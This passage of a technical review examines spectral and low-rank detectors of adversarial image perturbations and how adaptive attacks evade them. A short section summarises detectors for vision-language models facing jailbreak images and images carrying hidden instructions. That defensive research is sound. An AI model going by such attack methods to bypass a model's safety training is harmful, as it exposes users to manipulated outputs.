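The false positive rate can be worked out from another figure in the paper, the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged images that are really adversarial. If the test set has equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, then

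false positive rate = 2R/F1 − 1 − R

where R is the detection rate. For ImageNet at ε = 8/255, R is 0.993 and F1 is 0.871, so the false positive rate is about 29%. The same calculation for smaller budgets gives:

| ε | CIFAR-10, detected | CIFAR-10, false positives | ImageNet, detected | ImageNet, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 4% | 99.3% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 99.7% | 13% | 91.3% | 45% |
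| 2/255 | 94.7% | 28% | 72.0% | 67% |
| 1/255 | 77.3% | 41% | 56.3% | 55% |

The detector performs very well on CIFAR-10 at the largest budget. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, it is close to guessing, even though the attack still succeeded on every image. (*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, also from 2021, uses the same detector to question whether AutoAttack's usual budget is realistic.) The feature-map version did better on ImageNet, catching 98.7% of adversarial images at ε = 8/255 with about 5% false positives.

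The headline figures also come mostly from one kind of attack. AutoAttack's standard mode runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images for which the earlier ones failed to fool the network. The first, a version of PGD, probably succeeded on most images, leaving few for the others.

Lorenz and colleagues also tested each attack separately. On CIFAR-10, the image detector had F1 scores of 94 and 91 on the two versions of PGD. It scored 60 on FAB and 64 on Square Attack, both below the 67 that a detector would get by flagging every image.

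### Shah and colleagues on larger photographs

Shah, Raval and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, added a third feature, local entropy, which measures how random the pixels are in each small neighbourhood. They also replaced logistic regression with a small convolutional network, which can learn from the arrangement of the features. Their abstract contrasts 99% accuracy for FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 with 50% for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet. This comparison changes the attack and the dataset at once. The full results separate the two:

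| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| PGD | 99.2% | 96.7% |
| DeepFool | 72.6% | 51.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 62.6% | 50.7% |

Most of the drop in detection comes from the attack. Larger photographs hardly affected the detection of FGSM and PGD, but they removed the little success the detector had against the other two. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the size of the change per pixel. On ImageNet, their measure of relative change was almost 150 times as large for FGSM as for Carlini–Wagner. A minimum-norm attack on a larger photograph can spread its change over many more pixels, so each pixel needs to change less.

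When each feature was used alone against FGSM on ImageNet, local entropy, which is measured directly on the pixels, was 95.6% accurate, ahead of the Fourier phases at 93.4% and the magnitudes at 91.2%. The phases did no better than chance in SpectralDefense but worked well here, perhaps because a convolutional network can compare neighbouring phases and logistic regression cannot.

Shah and colleagues then trained a network to remove the perturbation from the images. After this repair, the classifier correctly labeled 72.1% of DeepFool images and 69.2% of Carlini–Wagner images.

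### Training on the wrong kind of photograph

Fourier waves extend across the whole image, so their magnitudes don't show where a disturbance is. Wavelets locate it better but measure its frequency less precisely. Wang and colleagues tried Krawtchouk polynomials as a compromise, a family of patterns whose frequency and position can both be adjusted. Their detector was between 81% and 99% accurate on ImageNet, depending on the network and the attack.

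The detector could be much less reliable when the clean images came from a different dataset than the one it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained one version on face photographs and tested it on ImageNet, using a universal perturbation (a single pattern that fools a network on many images). It detected 99.9% of the attacked images, but its accuracy was only 58.8% because it also flagged about 82% of the clean ones. Ordinary scenes contain more fine detail than faces, and the detector had apparently learned to treat such detail as a sign of tampering. Training on ImageNet and testing on faces gave accuracies above 99%.

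Noise in clean images causes similar mistakes. *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients* (2020) adds harmless noise to some of the clean training images so that the detector learns not to flag noise alone. Wang and colleagues did the same with Gaussian noise, and their accuracy on ImageNet was 88.6%, compared with 91.0% without it. This method covers only the kinds of noise that the defender thinks to include.

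### FeatureLens

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, reduce each image to 51 numbers and need no access to the classifier under attack:

- Nine describe the Fourier spectrum. They include the shares of energy in the low, middle and high frequencies, and the spectrum's entropy, which measures how evenly it is spread.
- Thirty-nine describe gradients, the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Thirty-six of these form a histogram of the directions in which brightness changes.
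- Two describe edges and texture.
- One measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images.

A small classifier then labels each image as adversarial or clean. With XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, accuracy was at least 99.5% on all four sets of attacks when the training and test attacks matched. Three of the sets were made with FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and the fourth was DAmageNet, a collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet.

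It is hard to tell how much the frequency features contribute. The share of energy in the middle frequencies and the spectral entropy ranked among the most useful features, along with some of the gradient features. But the ranking doesn't measure how well the detector would do without the frequency features, because the gradient features also respond to fine detail and might compensate for their absence. Yang and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked features, leaving 37, and performance fell by about five percentage points. Removing all nine frequency features would test their contribution more directly.

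FeatureLens also did well on attacks it was not trained on. The XGBoost version's average accuracy ranged from 92.4% after training on FGSM to 98.1% after training on DAmageNet, though these averages include a mixed test set that also contains the training attack. After training on Carlini–Wagner images, it was 89.8% accurate on DAmageNet, but its AUROC was 99.3%. Its scores still separated clean and adversarial images almost perfectly, so most of the errors must have come from a threshold that no longer suited the data.

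The most surprising result is the 99.7% accuracy on Carlini–Wagner images, since the image detectors of Harder and Shah were close to chance on that attack. Yang and colleagues may have used stronger settings, which produce larger perturbations. Or the clean and adversarial files may have been processed differently, such as by resizing or compression, and the detector learned to recognise the processing. Passing clean images through every step of the attack pipeline except the attack itself would test the second explanation.

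Yang and colleagues' proof that their features separate clean images from adversarial ones establishes very little. The first theorem is that the total shift in the features is at least as large as the shift in two of them, which is true of any list of numbers, even if neither of the two shifts. The second theorem separates each image from its own adversarial version, but the boundary may differ for every pair, and a working detector needs one boundary for all images.

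### Detectors for vision-language models

Vision-language models take images as well as text, and an attacker can alter an image to control what the model writes. A jailbreak image makes the model ignore its safety training. Other altered images carry a hidden instruction that the model follows while answering an unsuspecting user's question.

Yang and colleagues tested FeatureLens on jailbreak images. It was 86.8% accurate at ε = 16/255, 94.8% at ε = 64/255 and 98.2% with no limit on ε. Even the smallest of these limits is twice the usual one for attacks on classifiers.

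Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, use only two Fourier measurements. One is the ratio of the energy outside a central circle of the spectrum to the energy inside it. The circle has a radius of 8, so by the bound above, an image rebuilt from its contents has rank at most 17. The other measurement is a version of spectral entropy. Their full detector combines the average of these two with a second score, which compares the image's embedding (the list of numbers that the model's visual part computes from it) with those of known malicious images. The AUROCs on one model, LLaVA-1.6, were:

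| Score | Hidden instructions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Energy ratio | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Spectral entropy | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Both Fourier measurements | 86.5% | 87.3% |
| Embeddings, 32 known attacks | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| Embeddings, 64 known attacks | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| Fourier and embeddings, 32 known attacks | 95.4% | 95.2% |

The Fourier measurements are useful on their own, but adding them to the embeddings improves detection by only two or three points. Doubling the number of known attacks helps almost as much. The gain may also be partly luck, because Zhong and colleagues chose the weight of each score by its performance in these experiments, and the test on hidden instructions had only 25 clean images.

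Yang and colleagues' detector relies on attacks strengthening the high frequencies, while Zhong and colleagues' relies on attacks weakening them. A detector that looks for only one of these changes would fail on attacks that cause the other. Other detectors for these models do not use frequencies. For example, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector based on how strongly an image matches a collection of general text prompts.

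### When the high frequencies go down

An experiment on a different kind of attack shows that the direction matters. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026) studied super-resolution models, which sharpen an image before it goes to a classifier. An attacker can tamper with such a model so that its sharpened images look normal but the classifier mislabels them. They averaged the energy of each image's spectrum over rings around the centre, from coarse to fine, and trained XGBoost on the 256 averages.

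They compared this detector with the two image detectors from SpectralDefense on three super-resolution models. When the training and test images came from the same model, the ring averages had AUROCs between 92.6% and 99.7%, and the full set of magnitudes between 95.2% and 97.8%. The phases again performed at chance.

They then trained on two of the models and tested on the third. With SRCNN as the third, the ring detector labelled every adversarial image as clean. Tampering raised the energy of the finest waves in the other two models' images but mostly lowered it in SRCNN's. Training on all three models brought the AUROC on SRCNN back up to 93.4%, so the averages did contain the information needed for detection.

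### Comparing SVD and Fourier detectors

No published study appears to compare singular values and Fourier coefficients as detectors on the same adversarial images. Wang and colleagues compare their detector with one based on sine waves and wavelets, but not with one based on the SVD. Jere and colleagues relate rank to frequency but don't build a detector from either.

Results from separate papers allow only a rough comparison. For PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, Harder and colleagues detected 93.3% of attacks, and their other figures imply a false positive rate of about 6%. Kumar reported detecting 90% with about 10% false positives, though those CIFAR-10 results are doubtful for the reasons given earlier. The comparison is also uneven because Harder and colleagues trained their detector on PGD images, while Kumar's test used only clean images.

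A fair comparison would train the same classifier once on singular values and once on Fourier magnitudes. A CIFAR-10 image has 96 singular values, 32 for each colour channel, and 3,072 Fourier magnitudes, about half of which are duplicates. The Fourier detector should do better against stripes and chequerboards. The two detectors should perform more similarly against noise-like attacks, which disturb both the weak singular values and the high-frequency waves.

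## Do adversarial changes really lie in the high-rank part?

Detectors based on small singular values or high frequencies work only if attacks change those parts of an image, and not all attacks do. Attacks can succeed with only a few strong patterns, and the frequencies they use depend on the dataset and on the network's training. Some researchers describe adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise and others describe them as low-rank, but neither description holds in general. The two descriptions also conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "low-rank" for three different quantities and often call perturbations "high-frequency" only in comparison with clean photographs, which contain little fine detail.

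### The high-frequency view

The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes an early explanation of adversarial examples, in which people classify images mainly by their low frequencies but networks also use the high ones, so an attacker can change fine detail that people don't notice. This idea led to several defences that remove fine detail, for example by JPEG compression. According to *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021), the early success of these defences strengthened the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency, but most of the experiments used only CIFAR-10.

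*Trans-defense*, a recent example of the same view, reports that most of the perturbation falls in the three fine wavelet bands and the coarse band changes less. It tests small images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, but gives no measurements of this split. The four bands are the same size, so noise spread evenly over all frequencies would also put 75% of its energy in the three fine bands.

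In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on a network with ordinary training, took the Fourier transform of each successful perturbation, and averaged the magnitudes. They found that the energy was spread uniformly over the frequencies. They call these perturbations high-frequency only relative to natural images, whose energy is mostly in the low frequencies.

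In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used a finer wavelet split, which repeatedly divides both the coarse and the fine bands. They measured the cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial coefficients in each band. After three rounds of splitting, the similarity was lowest in the fine parts of the coarser bands, and the finest band had only the third-lowest similarity.

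This is also a relative measure. If the attack adds a perpendicular change of size 1, the similarity falls to 0.995 in a band with a clean size of 10, and to 0.71 in a band with a clean size of 1. The result therefore identifies the bands that change most relative to their clean content, which may not be the bands that hold most of the perturbation.

### Three meanings of "low-rank"

The term "low-rank" can refer to any of these quantities:

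- Matrix rank is the number of non-zero singular values of the perturbation E. It is rarely small in the strict sense, so researchers usually ask whether a few singular values hold most of the energy.
- Singular-value change is the difference that the perturbation makes to the image's own singular values, σᵢ′ − σᵢ.
- Direction count treats each perturbation as one long list of pixel values, which is a single direction in a space with one dimension per pixel value. It measures how many dimensions a set of useful perturbations fills.

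A perturbation can have full matrix rank without changing any singular value, as in the earlier two-by-two example, where the singular vectors turned by 45 degrees. A rank-one perturbation can also change every singular value. For example, adding 0.1 to all four entries of a two-by-two diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 1 changes its singular values to about 3.105 and 1.095.

The matrix rank of perturbations is also independent of how many directions they span. Changing one pixel of a 32 × 32 image is a rank-one perturbation, but the 1,024 possible single-pixel changes are all perpendicular to each other and together span the whole image space. A diagonal line across the same image is a single direction with matrix rank 32.

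The earlier finding by Jere and colleagues that ordinary networks use higher-rank components is about which parts of a clean image a network needs, not about perturbations.

### Attacks built from a few patterns

The strongest evidence about matrix rank comes from attacks that directly limit the rank of the perturbation. In *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024) wrote the perturbation in each colour channel as the product of a tall, thin matrix with r columns and a short, wide one, so its rank is at most r. The attack takes ten gradient steps on the two matrices and then scales their product to an L2 norm of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet.

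They tested it on 5,000 images from each dataset and measured the share that kept their original label. For the networks with ordinary training, the results were:

| Rank allowed, as a share of full rank | CIFAR-10 labels unchanged | ImageNet labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 100% (ordinary PGD) | 1.8% | 0.3% |

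On CIFAR-10, 10% of full rank means only three patterns per channel. These were enough to change the label of 92% of the images, compared with 98.2% for ordinary PGD at the same L2 size. (Clipping the altered pixels to the range from 0 to 1 can add some weak patterns afterwards, so the rank of the final change may be slightly higher.)

The low-rank attack was a little weaker against adversarially trained networks. At 10% of full rank, the share of images that kept their labels was two to six percentage points higher than under ordinary PGD.

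Savostianova and colleagues also ran ordinary PGD and truncated the final perturbation to low rank. This worked about as well as searching for a low-rank attack from the start. The strongest patterns in an ordinary PGD perturbation therefore seem to cause most of its effect, even though PGD does not limit its rank.

In another comparison, they gave both attacks the same nuclear norm, the sum of the perturbation's singular values. The low-rank attack was then much stronger. At 10% of full rank, only 0.2% of CIFAR-10 images kept their labels. But this comparison lets the low-rank attack make larger changes to the pixels. A perturbation with three equal singular values has about 3.3 times the L2 size of one with 32 equal singular values and the same sum. The comparison at equal L2 size is therefore a fairer test of whether a few patterns are enough.

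### Comparing a perturbation with shuffled pixels

A low-rank attack can succeed even if ordinary attacks spread their energy widely. Cho and colleagues measured how concentrated an ordinary perturbation is by comparing its singular values with those of the same perturbation after shuffling its pixels. Shuffling keeps every pixel value but removes the spatial pattern, so any difference in the singular values comes from that pattern. The leading singular values of the original perturbation were well above those of the shuffled version, and the later ones approached the shuffled values.

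The table below gives their measurements from ten face photographs, 512 pixels square. For comparison, the third column is calculated from random-matrix theory for a grid of independent noise:

| Strongest patterns kept | Share of perturbation energy | Share expected for pure noise | High-frequency share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.8% | 44.4% |
| 20 | 58.5% | 14% | 70.1% |
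| 50 | 83.2% | 31% | 93.1% |
| 100 | 94.2% | 53% | 99.1% |

The perturbation is much more concentrated than noise, but it still takes dozens of patterns to capture most of its energy. When Cho and colleagues repeated the attack from different random starting points, the leading patterns of the perturbations overlapped, most strongly in about the first 45. Random noise left over from the starting points would not overlap like this.

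The last column supports the idea that weak patterns tend to be fine ones, because nearly everything left after removing the strongest 50 patterns is high-frequency. But those 50 patterns hold so much of the total energy that they also contain about 62% of the perturbation's high-frequency energy, so removing the weak patterns removes less than half of the fine detail.

The perturbation as a whole is not especially high-frequency either. Cho and colleagues divide each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and use the standard JPEG table to classify 41 of the 64 waves as high-frequency. Evenly spread noise would therefore have a high-frequency share of 64%, but the perturbation's measured share was 42%.

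These perturbations were designed to disrupt face-swapping software by changing how a network encodes a person's identity, so attacks on classifiers may look different. A result in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) suggests that at least some classifier attacks produce similarly concentrated perturbations. Liu, Shi and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 images and rebuilt the perturbations from the top 20% of their singular values. The median L2 size rose from 2.27 to 2.44.

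Dropping singular values can only make a matrix smaller, so 2.44 can't be the size of the perturbations right after truncation. It is presumably their size after they were scaled up or otherwise adjusted until they fooled the network again. If so, fooling the network without 80% of the patterns took a perturbation only about 7% larger.

This figure also gives a rough estimate of the share of the perturbation's energy in the top patterns. Suppose the network is nearly linear close to the image, and the original perturbation points in the most damaging direction. Truncating the perturbation and scaling it up to restore its effect then increases its size by a factor of 1/√s, where s is the share of energy that truncation keeps. An increase from 2.27 to 2.44 corresponds to s = 87%. If the perturbation were pure noise, truncation would keep only about 54% of its energy, and the attacker would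 need a perturbation about 37% larger.

### What the changed singular values show

Liu and colleagues also measured the relative change in each singular value of the image. They used PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks on several kinds of network, with 1,000 images in each test. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% were on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. They conclude that the perturbations are low-rank.

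That conclusion doesn't follow, because a full-rank perturbation can also produce mostly small relative changes. The earlier pattern of random signs at ε = 8/255, for example, almost certainly has full rank but typically changes a singular value of 10 by less than 1%. A histogram for random noise of the same size would show how much of the 70% is specific to attacks.

Savostianova and colleagues observe that PGD mainly affects part of the image's singular-value spectrum, and similarly infer that the perturbation is approximately low-rank. Their low-rank attacks are much better evidence for this than the observation is.

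In *Singular Regularization with Information Bottleneck Improves Model's Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested the role of the singular values by swapping them. They took the SVD of each adversarial image and its clean original, rebuilt the adversarial image with its own singular vectors but the clean image's singular values, and classified the result. The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with four types of adversarial training.

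The swap raised accuracy under every attack, slightly for PGD and by a large amount for Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack. Li and colleagues conclude that the adversarial information in PGD images is split about equally between singular values and singular vectors, while in images from the other two attacks it is mainly in the singular values.

However, the swap may restore labels only because they are fragile. It changes the image only by the total change in its singular values, which by Mirsky's bound is at most the L2 size of the perturbation and can be much less. For a small, noise-like perturbation of a 32 × 32 channel, only about 1/32 of the energy goes into the singular values, to first order, and the rest goes into the singular vectors. The swap is then less than a fifth the size of the attack, though rising tail values would make it larger.

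Carlini–Wagner images often revert after mild edits, so their large gain doesn't require singular values to play a special role. This explanation is less convincing for AutoAttack, since most of its successful images probably come from a version of PGD. Li and colleagues could separate the explanations by also changing each adversarial image by the same L2 distance in a random direction. They could also put the adversarial singular values into the clean image, which should cause misclassification if those values contain most of the attack.

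### What the low-rank proof bounds

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that perturbations are low-rank, but it limits the number of directions, not the matrix rank. The proof uses the Jacobian, a table with one row for each class and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that class's logit changes as that pixel value changes.

Near a given image, the smallest perturbation that lets class k overtake the correct class y is approximately

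δ = m · w / ‖w‖², with w = J_k − J_y

where m is the correct class's lead, and J_k and J_y are the two classes' rows in the Jacobian. More generally, every gradient that an attack computes at this point is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. With C classes there are C rows, so all these gradients lie in a space of at most C dimensions. This is far fewer than the number of pixel values, and the argument is correct up to here.

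But each row is an image, which can have any matrix rank. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and w is a diagonal line across a 224 × 224 greyscale image. Every useful gradient points along w, so there is only one direction, but w has rank 224 when reshaped into an image. For ImageNet, the proof's limit of 1,000 dimensions is larger than 224, the maximum rank of a 224 × 224 channel.

The bound also applies only at one point. The Jacobian changes as the attack moves the image, so the steps of one attack can together span more than C dimensions, and attacks on different images can span even more. PGD with an L∞ limit usually takes the sign of each gradient entry, which can move the step outside the space.

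This matters for one of the uses Liu and colleagues suggest, which is to save memory during adversarial training by storing each perturbation as a product of two thin matrices. This requires each perturbation to have low matrix rank, which the proof doesn't establish, so the proposal needs support from experiments such as those by Savostianova and colleagues.

Their own attack relies on a low direction count instead. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data, on gradients from a different classifier, then use it to limit the directions that a black-box attack tries. On ImageNet, this reduced the median L2 size of the perturbations from one such attack, HopSkipJump, from 1.63 to 1.07 against a vision transformer and from 2.05 to 1.40 against an EfficientNet. The improvement suggests that different networks share many useful directions, whatever the matrix rank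 of each perturbation.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already estimated how many perpendicular directions can each raise a classifier's error by a given amount. In a linear approximation, up to nine perpendicular directions can each fool the classifier if the attacker's perturbation can be three times as large as the smallest successful one, and up to 100 if it can be ten times as large.

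According to *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), an attack restricted to a smaller space can succeed only if that space overlaps with the classifier's gradient. A random space with a tenth of the dimensions captures about √0.1, or 32%, of the gradient's length, so an attack in that space must be roughly three times as large as an unrestricted one. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) tests this kind of attack by drawing a new random space for each image and running PGD inside it, and notes that specially chosen spaces are likely to work better.

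Rank-three attacks on CIFAR-10 are not restricted in this way, because the attacker chooses new patterns for each image. Their success is therefore not direct evidence of how many directions attacks share.

### The dataset and the training

If perturbations follow the classifier's gradients, their frequencies should depend on what the classifier has learned to use. Maiya and colleagues tested this by computing the gradient of the network's top score under PGD and splitting it into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the gradients tended towards high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them lower. On Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, the gradients were already in the low-to-middle range before adversarial training.

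Maiya and colleagues found the same pattern with another network design and with L2 attacks, and they resized the larger images to check that image size did not explain it. Their pictures of the spectra use histogram equalisation, which stretches small differences across the whole colour scale, so the pictures show the direction of the difference better than its size. This may be one reason why CIFAR-10 looks high-frequency in their results but evenly spread in those of Yin and colleagues.

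In a second experiment, Maiya and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, then tested the networks on normal images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny-ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 network can apparently learn to do without most of the coarse information that an ImageNet network needs.

Part of the high-frequency content may come from the attack rather than the network. Maiya and colleagues point out that taking the sign of each gradient entry moves some low-frequency energy into the high frequencies. The sign of a sine wave is a square wave, which has 19% of its energy at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of the original frequency. Taking the sign can also raise the matrix rank, because a slanted sine wave has rank at most two and each extra wave can add up to two more.

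In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Huang, Lin and colleagues separated the effect of the network from that of the dataset by training three networks on each dataset: one normally, one on images without their high frequencies, and one with adversarial training. They averaged the spectra of PGD perturbations over 2,000 test images. Within the same dataset, perturbations for the network trained on low frequencies were concentrated at low frequencies, mostly inside the square region of the spectrum kept in its training images. Perturbations for the adversarially trained network also tended toward low frequencies.

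Training a network on low frequencies did not make it robust, because the attack moved to the frequencies that the network used. On CIFAR-10, this network was 92.03% accurate on clean images but only 0.05% accurate under PGD. The adversarially trained network was 81.98% accurate on clean images and 51.69% accurate under PGD.

Huang and colleagues also filtered the perturbations before adding them to clean images, which measures how much damage each part does. For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the high-frequency part did more damage than a low-frequency part of the same bandwidth, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the low-frequency part did more. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so resolution can't explain why their results differ.

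Adversarial training also seems to concentrate perturbations in fewer singular patterns. Savostianova and colleagues found that PGD perturbations had smaller nuclear norms on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. If the perturbations had equal L2 sizes, as in their main experiments, a smaller nuclear norm means the energy was concentrated in fewer patterns. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations shifted towards low frequencies after adversarial training, and that the perturbations' spectra came to resemble those of natural images.

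More recent work has found similar results. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary ImageNet network relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The ImageNet network was a vision transformer, which may explain part of the difference. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* reports that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial images cause the errors in convolutional networks, while the low and middle frequencies cause them in transformers.

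Attacks may also work at frequencies they don't normally use. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) limited PGD to either low or high frequencies and attacked a vision-language model with 400 samples at ε = 8/255. Both attacks scored between 79% and 96% on the paper's two measures of success, and their scores on each measure differed by at most about three points. Yin and colleagues had predicted this for ordinary image classifiers, because random noise at almost any frequency caused many errors.

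### Which claims can hold together?

The earlier example with singular values of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 showed that an attack can put most of its energy in an image's low-rank part and still be easiest to see in the high-rank part. We don't know how much of a real attack's energy falls in each part. Savostianova, Cho and Liu's groups all measured how concentrated a perturbation is from its own SVD, whose strongest patterns may be weak or absent in the image. The chequerboard attack on a grey image, for example, has rank one but lies entirely in the image's high-rank part. None of these studies reports splitting each perturbation along the clean image's singular vectors, which a direct answer would require.

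The measurements are consistent with perturbations that are more concentrated than noise, contain more fine detail than photographs, and change the weakest singular values most in relative terms. Attacks do not have to be high-frequency, since low-frequency attacks also succeed. The measurements also do not show that every effective perturbation has low matrix rank. Three patterns per channel are often enough on CIFAR-10, but an attacker can use all 32 if that is harder to detect.

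## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from attacks aimed only at the classifier. Those attacks leave a trace, but the rates don't establish that every successful attack must. If the detector uses a fixed statistic, there are usually many images that fool the classifier and still get a normal score, and an attacker who knows the statistic can search for them.

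A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an attacker can change it in 3,072 independent directions. If the detector outputs a single score, keeping that score steady rules out, to a first approximation, only the direction in which it changes fastest. The attacker can't use the part of the classifier's gradient that lies along that direction. If the cosine of the angle between the gradient and that direction is 0.3, the rest of the gradient has √(1 − 0.3²), or about 95%, of the original length, and the attacker needs a perturbation only about 5% larger. Evasion requires a much larger perturbation only if nearly every change that fools the classifier also raises the score. After studying ten detectors, including the PCA detectors described earlier, Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic to them.

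### How far a low-rank change can move the tail

For tests based on the smallest singular values, there is also an exact limit. If the perturbation E has rank r, then for every i

σᵢ₊ᵣ(A + E) ≤ σᵢ(A)  and  σᵢ(A + E) ≥ σᵢ₊ᵣ(A)

where σᵢ( ) is the i-th singular value of the matrix in brackets, or zero if i is past the end of the list. The size of E does not appear in either inequality.

The first inequality follows from the Eckart–Young theorem. Adding E to the clean image's first i − 1 patterns gives a matrix of rank at most i − 1 + r. This matrix differs from A + E only by the clean image's remaining patterns, so its spectral-norm distance from A + E is σᵢ(A). By the theorem, no matrix of that rank can be closer to A + E than σᵢ₊ᵣ(A + E), so σᵢ₊ᵣ(A + E) cannot exceed σᵢ(A). Swapping the clean and altered images gives the second inequality.

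Take a clean image with eight singular values and a perturbation of rank one:

| Position | Clean value | Lowest possible after the change | Highest possible after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | no limit |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Under Kumar's rule, the tail starts at the fifth singular value, which is 1% of the largest, and the clean tail energy is 1.30. After a rank-one change of any size, the tail energy must lie between 0.30 and 10.29.

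A rise from 1.30 to 10.29 could still trigger an alarm, so low rank alone does not hide an attack. How far a low-rank attack can raise the tail energy depends on how steeply the clean singular values fall around the start of the tail. If each value were 95% of the one before, a rank-three change could raise the tail energy by at most 36%. In Kumar's combined colour matrix, three patterns in each channel add up to rank nine. If each of that matrix's values were 90% of the one before, the tail energy could rise by a factor of at most 6.7. Kumar's upper threshold for CIFAR-10 is about 220 times the lower one, so many images would stay below the upper threshold even after such a rise.

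An attacker can avoid even this movement by building the change only from the clean image's first k left and right singular vectors. The other singular values then do not change, and the tail energy stays the same as long as the altered values remain larger than those in the tail. This is the single-image equivalent of leaving the late components of dataset PCA unchanged. Savostianova and colleagues' rank-three attacks on CIFAR-10 do not show how well this approach would work, because those attacks could use patterns that were not in the image.

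In practice, the bound is not exact, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a rank-one change, but a pixel that starts at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05. After clipping, the actual change depends on where the bright pixels are, and it can have a much higher rank. If clipping adds a correction C to the planned change, a more general form of Weyl's bound gives

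σᵢ₊ᵣ(A + E + C) ≤ σᵢ(A) + ‖C‖

so a little clipping loosens the limit only a little. The same formula covers rounding to 8 bits, for which ‖C‖ is about 0.03 in a 224 × 224 channel.

### ME-Net

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the most thoroughly tested low-rank defence. It deletes random pixels from each image and fills the gaps by estimating a low-rank matrix. The classifier is trained on these rebuilt images, and every test image is rebuilt in the same way. ME-Net tries to classify adversarial images correctly instead of flagging them, so the relevant measure is its accuracy under attack.

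Yang and colleagues ran white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and up to 1,000 steps. The rebuilding step has no usable gradient, so the attacks replaced it with a simple approximation when computing gradients. Two further attacks used knowledge of the defence. One started from the rebuilt image, and the other kept its changes within the space spanned by the original image's strongest singular vectors.

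Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then re-evaluated ME-Net with the same limit on ε. They noticed that the earlier attacks had not dealt properly with its randomness. ME-Net deletes different pixels each time, so a gradient computed from one deletion may not help against the next. They averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step. The table shows accuracy under each attack:

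| Attack | ME-Net | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, standard white-box | 40.8% | 52.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, starting from the rebuilt image | 41.5% | 62.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, strongest patterns only | 64.9% | 74.7% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, standard white-box | 35% | 50% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, averaged gradients | 15% | 32% |

The stronger attack needed no extra distortion. On the same network design, adversarial training alone gave more than 40% accuracy, so adding ME-Net made the classifier less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used during training was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

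Yang and colleagues' main version of the rebuilding step minimises the sum of the singular values, while most of the re-evaluation used a faster version that discards small ones. On CIFAR-10, the faster version hardly filled in the missing pixels, so the 15% figure is weak evidence about low-rank reconstruction itself. But the averaged attack also reduced the main version's accuracy to 13% without adversarial training.

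The attack restricted to the strongest patterns matters for tail-based detectors because it is close to an attack that would leave the tail unchanged. It lowered ME-Net's accuracy from 94.9% on clean images to 64.9%, a smaller drop than the unrestricted attack caused. The restriction therefore weakened the attack, at least against a network trained on low-rank images. Tramèr and colleagues did not repeat the restricted attack with averaged gradients, so the restriction may weaken attacks less than this result suggests.

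### Frequency-based defences

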